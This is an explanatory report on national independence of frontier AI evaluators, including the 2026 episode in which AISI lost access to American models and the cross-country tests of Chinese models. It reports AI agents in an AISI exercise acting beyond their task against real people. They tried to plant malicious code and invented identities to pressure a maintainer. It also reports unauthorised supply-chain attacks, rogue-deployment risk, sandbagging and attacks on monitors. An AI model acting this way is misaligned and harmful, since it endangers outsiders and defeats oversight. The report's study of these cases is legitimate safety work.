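# Whether frontier AI safety evaluations need evaluators independent of the developer's nation

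## What it would mean for an evaluator to be independent of the developer's country

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. These models can help people write malware or work on biological weapons, and they sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend. Several developers therefore let outsiders test a new model before releasing it. An evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model, or checks a developer's safety claims, and reports the result.

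Most evaluators with this pre-release access are American or British. The AI Evaluator Forum, through which evaluation organisations agree on common standards, started in December 2025 with eight founding members. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists all eight as based in the United States and the United Kingdom. Readers elsewhere have to decide how far to trust tests of American models by Americans and their closest allies. A rule could require an evaluator from another country. Its effect would depend on what evaluators do and on which of at least four senses of "from another country" the rule used.

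### Evaluations and audits

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built up a testing team since November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its testing techniques. In the least resource-intensive, staff put a large set of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In agent tests, staff connect the model to software tools and give it a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise to find something hidden in a target computer system. Experts also probe the model by hand (red teaming), sometimes following the steps of a particular crime and sometimes starting from a broad goal such as making a lot of money. The slowest technique is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.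 AISI estimated that an automated round would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that the most intensive testing would take several weeks.

AISI did not present its results as safety certificates, because it judged the science too young for anyone to declare a model safe with confidence. Part of the difficulty is logical, since a test can prove that a model is able to write a working cyberattack but not that it is unable to. A tester who fails to get one may have asked badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

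An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or organisation and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. A frontier AI audit, in their sense, does both, using non-public information and judging the company against stated standards. An evaluator might report what share of a set of hacking tasks a model solved, while an auditor might read decision logs, interview staff and report that the company had followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they estimate very roughly would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor trusts most of the company's statements. At the highest, which they consider infeasible today, the auditor could detect deliberate deception, including even fairly small hidden training runs. Illinois will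 require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Developers describe outside testing more narrowly. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, leaves aside wider auditing and gives outside assessors three jobs: confirming the developer's own tests, checking its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or labour the developer lacks. An assessor that only supplies extra labour hardly needs independence from anyone, because nobody relies on it to contradict the developer.

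### What evaluators need to see

With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send queries to a model and read its answers, much as a customer does. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no more than this. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before it answers). "White-box" access covers the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. Evaluators may also need company documents, training details and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests. Without that version, an evaluator can't tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote interface.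 OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought.

Evaluators need access inside the company to answer some questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for risks that arise while a company is already using the model internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. OpenAI has begun to admit small teams on more limited terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, one team will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests.

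An evaluator's nationality starts to matter as its access deepens. An evaluator who can only send queries learns little that a paying customer could not learn later, but one who can inspect weights or security documents could do serious damage. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict which information foreign nationals can see. The developer's consent may therefore not be enough. Secrecy can also protect the evaluator's tests. MINT Research describes a pilot between Google DeepMind and the audit organisation AVERI in which Google cannot see the test prompts and so cannot prepare its model for them.

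### Independence from the developer

Most existing rules concern the evaluator's ties to the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by a frontier company, do no other significant business with one, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. Its condition on independence does not mention country.

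Payment is the most familiar problem. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the direct financial incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may still not get access to its next model. Evaluators that refuse payment face the same pressure. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access that they provide.

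Staff shareholdings are hard to restrict because many people with the right skills used to work for the developers and still hold their shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the audited company and have everyone else disclose theirs. They argue that a total ban might leave too few qualified people. An evaluator's ownership can also change. In January 2026, Apollo Research went from being a nonprofit project to an investor-funded company that also builds products for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved board seats for directors with a mandate to put its mission first. Even so, if a developer it evaluates became a large customer for those products, the Forum's condition on other business would apply.

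Control over publication may matter most to an outside reader. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, assessors must submit research for written approval before publishing it, and their own work is confidential if it came from using an unreleased model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and it may be no more than that, but readers cannot see what the review removed. The same restrictions would apply to an evaluator from Brazil or Japan who signed the same contract.

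### Four kinds of national independence

A developer's home country is the country where it is based and whose government can give it orders. An evaluator can be independent of that country in any of four ways. Its staff can be citizens of other countries, which affects their personal loyalties and which secrets they may lawfully see. The organisation can be registered and do most of its work elsewhere. It can be free of control or funding by the home government, which could otherwise choose its priorities and cut its budget. It can also be beyond the reach of that government's legal orders, which can force an evaluator to hand over records or keep quiet even if it has never taken public money.

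A British citizen who works at an American nonprofit is foreign only by passport. Her employer is in the United States and has to obey American courts, and export controls might keep her from files that her American colleagues can open. A rule based on citizenship would count her work as foreign oversight, even though she may see less than her colleagues. Funding complicates the case further, because an American organisation can run partly on foreign governments' money. METR's donors include AISI, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office.

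An American firm's London office is the opposite case. Its staff may all be British and work under British law, yet the parent company can overrule their report or close the office, and an American court can order the parent to produce records under its control wherever the staff keep them. Apollo Research comes close to this case. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the think tank CEPA, describes it as headquartered in London, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* mentions a new San Francisco office. It is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company formed under American state law, so it is probably legally American, though a rule based on addresses would count it as British.

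AISI, a government institute of an allied state, does best by this standard. It is based in London, the British government controls and funds it, and the US government cannot give it orders. It can still depend on American goodwill. CEPA points out that it cannot impose decisions on companies, so it tests what developers agree to show it. Freedom from a government's orders is worth less when the evaluator needs that government or its companies to grant access. It is also not always clear which evaluator counts as foreign. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but is based in London, so one could fairly call AISI's tests of its models British oversight of a British laboratory.

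The main evaluators in late 2026 include the following. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing unit.

| Evaluator | Country | Funding | Developers it has worked with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | United Kingdom | Government, about £66 million a year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Brundage and colleagues; CEPA |
| CAISI | United States | Government | OpenAI, Anthropic | Brundage and colleagues |
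| METR | United States | Donations, including from AISI; a small European AI Office contract | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | METR |
| Apollo Research | Headquarters in London, office in San Francisco | Investors, some philanthropy | OpenAI; in 2025 "all major labs" | CEPA; Apollo Research; Apollo Research |
| Transluce | United States | Nonprofit | OpenAI (pilot agreed in November 2026) | Transluce |

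China has its own AI safety institute, but as of January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release.

### Rules and what they guard against

A nationality rule selects or bars evaluators by country. An exclusion rule bars evaluators from the developer's home country. For American models, it would disqualify METR, Transluce and CAISI, and also Apollo if the rule went by place of incorporation. An inclusion rule requires at least one evaluator from another country alongside any domestic ones. This keeps the existing evaluators eligible but lets one more group see the developer's secrets.

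The case for either rule rests largely on home-country bias, the habit of judging work from one's own country more favourably than its quality warrants. Affiliation bias is the same favouritism based on a tie to the author's institution, employer or circle, and an evaluator from another country can still have it. AISI hired from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which according to CEPA helped it win the companies' trust, but this also gives sceptics reason to question how hard former colleagues will press one another. Capture happens when an evaluator or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check, and it can begin with free access and a wish to see the next model. The main risk to weigh against any gain in credibility is leakage, in which secrets seen during an evaluation reach people who should not have them.

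### Who has to believe the result

An evaluation may have to convince the public in the developer's home country, the governments of its allies, or rival governments, and these audiences distrust different people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, examined the most capable internal models at the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

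An American reader mainly wants to know whether the companies paid for the findings or cut any of them. METR can answer that fairly well, since it takes no money from the companies and stated that, except where noted, the redactions in the published version removed nothing important to its conclusions. A foreign evaluator would add little for this reader. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing.

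A French or Japanese official could accept all of this and still have no way to know whether the American government's own classified tests, which began in June 2026, turned up something worse. Nor could the official know whether an organisation in Berkeley could publish a finding that Washington wanted to keep quiet. CEPA reports that governments do not want to depend on the companies' claims or on classified American assessments. A test by AISI is very useful to them because another government has seen the model and can give its own account of it.

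A Chinese official has to consider that METR, the companies and the American government may be acting together. The official would probably believe METR's warning that American companies might lose track of their own agents more readily than its finding that a large rogue deployment could not stay hidden. An American body has no obvious reason to invent the warning, whereas the reassuring finding is convenient for the companies and rests partly on information that outsiders cannot check. Brundage and colleagues doubt that competing governments would give each other deep access, and they suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. Their highest level of assurance, meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, may need auditors from several jurisdictions as well as security clearances.

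AISI would struggle in that role. Its partnership with Washington rests on Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network that includes both countries. This tie reassures Washington about British testers but would give Beijing a reason to discount them. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, can imagine China being warned about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Beijing could act on such a warning with little to lose, even if it doubted the source, but it would have to trust the source to accept a British assurance that an American model was safe.

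## Britain's tests of American models, and the weeks it lost access

AISI, a British government body, already does roughly what an inclusion rule would require. It has tested American models before release since the winter of 2023–24, although no law obliges the companies to allow it. In September 2026 news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. In October the White House reportedly reversed its position. This episode is the closest there has been to a trial of an inclusion rule.

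### Testing by agreement

The UK government set up the institute in November 2023 because it thought governments needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it. AISI later said that having a state body do the work also lets testers bring national-security expertise to their evaluations.

By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before release. In April it agreed with its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. In May it announced plans for an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. The two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November and an OpenAI model in December.

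The companies took part in these tests voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Only new legislation would give it that power. The companies had their own reasons to agree, since AISI looks for ways around a model's safeguards and developers want to learn of these before criminals exploit them.

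The access deepened over time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it never sold, and internal security information. The researchers also saw early safeguards and data from the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. By July 2026 AISI could run models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their cyber classifiers switched off. It was also attacking the systems frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents, to see whether it could get past them.

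The best-documented effect of this work is on safeguards. Ticong reports that findings from the 2025 tests led Anthropic to change its defences. Citing a government annual report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The UK government also says that AISI's findings strengthen the safeguards in real systems. None of them credits AISI with delaying or stopping a release. Their claims also come mostly from parties that benefit if the tests look useful, since Anthropic gains from seeming well tested and the British government funds the institute.

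Other tests produced findings but no known change to a product. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research in simulations where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, though refusals to do the work were frequent. AISI later ran an expanded test on early versions of two more Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

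### The June export order

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told American agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government secure access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release to "trusted partners" (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). The White House had finished the framework by early August, in the form of voluntary tests of a model's hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

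The second step was far more abrupt. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and information to foreigners. The directive barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited set of users with some of the safeguards lifted. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic argued that it therefore had to switch both models off for everyone.

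Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case, that it could draw similar abilities out of rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through an open process set out in statute. Some observers suspected a grudge. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the administration wanted to punish Anthropic or was extremely hawkish about national security, and he mocked the idea of banning Britain.

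On its face, the order covered AISI, since most of a British government institute's staff are presumably foreign nationals under American law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* mentions no exemption for allied governments, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the law firm was advising companies that use the models.

In practice AISI either kept Mythos 5 or soon got it back. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that the restrictions were temporary. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 that were under way by 25 July, so the order could have kept AISI from the model for at most about six weeks. According to Ticong, Mythos 5 was still open only to selected American organisations after that, yet AISI could test it. That looks like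 an exception made for a trusted ally, and a government can decline to make the same exception for the next model.

The order would also have hindered American evaluators with foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig reads such controls as covering foreign employees and contractors who use a model even indirectly, so an American nonprofit would have had to bar a British employee from using Fable 5.

### The September models

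Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never before bypassed the institute in this way. The model is meant for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and at first only vetted American organisations could use it. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The US government therefore already had some say over who would get the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request about AISI.

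In the same week, the institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places in its "critical" class for cyber ability. It could presumably also have used Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the model behind Mythos 5.1, as any customer could. But Fable 5.1 was a poor substitute because it blocks much of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 will do.

The *Financial Times* reported the omission about a week after the launch. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writes that it raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models. The British government stayed calm in public, and its Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic.

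On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly covered the models launched that week (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the Politico story to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Neither company would comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

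On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Developers could again share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Reuters and Politico describe the original demand as a request, but Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had ordered the companies to stop sharing.

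Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the *Telegraph* report. AISI had also missed whatever time it would normally have had with the model before launch. That time matters most because a developer can still change the model's safeguards before anyone outside uses it.

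### The American reason and the British response

A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. This makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Whoever runs it first learns of weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired, so a government would want its own agencies to go first. Every extra organisation with early access is also another place from which the model could be stolen. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the companies' own defences would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the models could already be stolen without AISI's access, which adds some further risk.

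The official also gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", which is unrelated to security, so AISI could not resolve it by meeting security demands. The official described the policy as applying to every new frontier model. If so, either the policy was recent or American agencies had worked very fast, because AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview before release in the spring and GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. American agencies may have finished testing Astra before AISI began.

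Testing models in an "America first" sequence could shut AISI out even if nobody refused it access. AISI estimates that it needs at least a week or two with a model. If American agencies used the full 30 days that the June order allows, and the company released the model on day 31 because a rival was about to launch, AISI would get no time to test it beforehand. A second evaluator could be useful before release only if both evaluators tested at the same time or the developer waited for both to finish.

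Britain responded mainly by lobbying and did not try to make testing compulsory. In a speech planned for 12 October, Narayan was due to warn that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves and to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill, according to Butcher. The changes concern the reporting of AI-related breaches by companies that run critical infrastructure and would not give AISI any right of access. On the same day, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. This is a sensible position for a body that has just regained its access by asking, but it leaves AISI as dependent on goodwill as it was in August.

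AISI does not seem to have softened its findings to regain access. On 28 September, during the dispute, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people then install. An evaluator trying to please Washington would probably have published this result at another time. But one report does not settle the matter, and outsiders cannot see any findings AISI chose not to publish.

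### AISI's own lapse

A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI disclosed a failure of its own. In late July, during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, some of the AI agents it was testing used their internet connection to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no resulting harm outside AISI, though AISI conceded that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being watchful.

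The exercise consisted of 122 runs on seven models. In 10 runs an agent went beyond its task, and AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had opened the internet connection to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs a badly written prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, and nobody was watching any of the runs live.

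AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. It resumed most testing that week. The pause therefore covered most of the time AISI spent without Mythos 5.1. Even if Anthropic had handed over the model on 1 September, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on it for about another four weeks.

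No official cited this incident as the reason for the White House's request, which covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic and had the stated aim of securing American systems. The incident may have mattered more to Anthropic, which had paused some external cyber evaluations in August and tightened containment. If so, the company had its own reason to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI, in addition to any pressure from Washington.

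The incident is a weak argument against foreign evaluators. AISI described it as one of several across the sector. Anthropic reported other incidents, outside AISI's tests, in which a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet after it had been told it had no connection. Those tests also ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such work. The common causes are powerful agents, disabled safeguards and poor containment, which can occur together at an evaluator in California as easily as at one in London. Requiring all evaluators, whatever their nationality, to prove their containment before they receive a model would address the danger directly.

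An evaluator's nationality may matter more after something goes wrong. American courts and agencies can demand records from an American nonprofit, but they would have to ask the British government for AISI's. In this case the difference was small, because AISI published an account, warned the software platform GitHub and said it would ask METR, an American body, to review the incident. Anthropic also brought in METR to investigate its own incidents. The American government might learn less from an evaluator whose own government is more secretive, so it might reasonably ask for a right to investigate before letting that evaluator see a dangerous model.

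### A veto for the developer's government

The American government stopped or delayed foreign access twice in four months. In June it issued a binding order, but in September Anthropic appears to have complied with a request alone, since AISI had no legal claim to the models and an AI company has much more to fear from the American government than from the British one. Parliament could strengthen AISI's position by making its tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. But no British law can oblige an American company to break an American export order, and a company facing conflicting requirements would probably withdraw the model from Britain.

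The White House decided to make Britain wait, so an agreement between technical institutes would not have prevented the delay. AISI and CAISI were already on good terms and had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. AISI was unusually well placed to regain access. According to Bloomberg, it is the world's best-funded government AI body. Britain is also one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, and a minister could take up AISI's case in private. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and few of them could expect a reversal within weeks.

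The American government could use the same power to keep out a foreign evaluator that an inclusion rule required, much as states can refuse particular inspectors under arms-control treaties. If the developer could then release the model anyway, the government could exempt any model it considered sensitive, and those are the models other countries most want tested. If the developer could not release the model, the government could block an American product by keeping the evaluator out. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous, which Anthropic had wanted it to do in June. Companies on bad terms with the administration would have the most to fear from a rule that blocked release.

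A more modest rule could let the release go ahead but require the developer to disclose that a foreign evaluator had not tested the model, and who had prevented the test. In September, the developer would have had to disclose the missing test of Mythos 5.1 on launch day. Instead, the public learned of it from a newspaper a week later, and waited another two weeks to learn that the White House had been asking companies to hold models back.

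## American, British and Chinese tests of Chinese models

The White House could keep new American models from AISI because only the developers hold the weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can run these "open-weight" models on their own servers, and neither the developer nor its government can stop an evaluator from testing them. American, British, Japanese and Chinese evaluators have all tested such models, in some cases the same one. If nationality changes what an evaluator finds, the effect should appear in these results. The comparison is only a rough natural experiment, because the evaluators also used different benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and settings, and tested at different times.

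### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the American government's testing unit, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The benchmarks covered five domains, and two of the benchmarks were not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is ARC-AGI-2, a "semi-private" set of abstract reasoning puzzles that a few third parties may have received. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek's model and two American models solved.

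| Benchmark | Domain | Public | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
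| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Combined ability score | | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The last row comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. A plain average would be misleading, since 90% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. Item response theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its version, model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

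p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

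CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

CAISI converted scores into months by plotting them against release dates and drawing trend lines through each country's leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier. A lag in months also depends on how fast American models were improving. If they had improved twice as fast, the same difference in ability would have been a lag of about four months.

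The method summarizes each model's ability across all domains in a single score, which suits DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly because its performance is uneven. The model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 14 points lower than it on hacking. Its overall score of 800 doesn't show this difference and depends heavily on how CAISI weighted the domains.

### DeepSeek's own figures and the case for private tests

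According to DeepSeek's data, the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The company and the American government therefore disagreed by six months on how far the model lagged behind the frontier.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, not from how the model performs on a given test. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, the model either beat Opus 4.6 or came within five points of it. It fell far behind on the other three, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Under CAISI's weighting rule, these three would carry half the total weight, because ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond were each the only test in their domain.

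Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench for faulty tasks, or for tasks that happen to resemble what American companies train their models to do. CAISI says it committed to its suite before seeing results, which would have prevented it from dropping benchmarks on which the Chinese model did well. But the suite could still have favoured American models from the start, perhaps unintentionally.

The argument for private tests is that public tasks and their solutions circulate online and end up in training data, and that developers can practise on them. Either would be expected to produce high public scores and much lower private ones. But DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may be weaker at long tasks with many steps. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so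 that score is less certain than the others.

A second set of tests, written in another country, would help to settle this. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) provides one for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the British institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking. The British tests therefore also put DeepSeek's model behind Opus 4.6 at hacking, but they cannot confirm the overall figure of eight months because they covered only hacking.

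CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise, because filtering by price removed the models against which DeepSeek V4 Pro looks cheapest. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which companies charge). Only OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini remained. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI did not filter by price and compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which did equally well on the short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's model at $0.28.

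CAISI can reply that a buyer would compare DeepSeek with the cheapest American model that does the job, and GPT-5.4 mini had a similar ability score of 749. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the British one would think that Chinese models save nearly all of the cost, rather than the small amount shown in the American one.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, four months older, in hacking. UK AISI also found it level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it was level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security firm Irregular,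 likewise found that the model had comparable technical depth on bounded tasks but solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack chains, on which three American models did better.

This agreement is good evidence that CAISI did not invent the gap. It is weaker evidence against a bias that the two governments share, because they cooperate closely and CAISI ran some of its tests on Inspect, software that AISI built.

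CAISI's treatment of GLM-5.2 does not look hostile. For the mathematics benchmarks it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It reported that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack the model when it was working as an agent, and that the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and that it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

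Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 41.7% and Opus 4.8 at 60.7%. Readers who distrust a private test can compare the models on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

The set-up favours American developers in one respect, at least in principle. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it queried the American models through cloud services, so the text of its private tests left its servers only when it tested American models. An American company that kept those queries could use them to prepare its next model, and Z.ai could not. A sceptical Chinese reader would want to know what prevents this.

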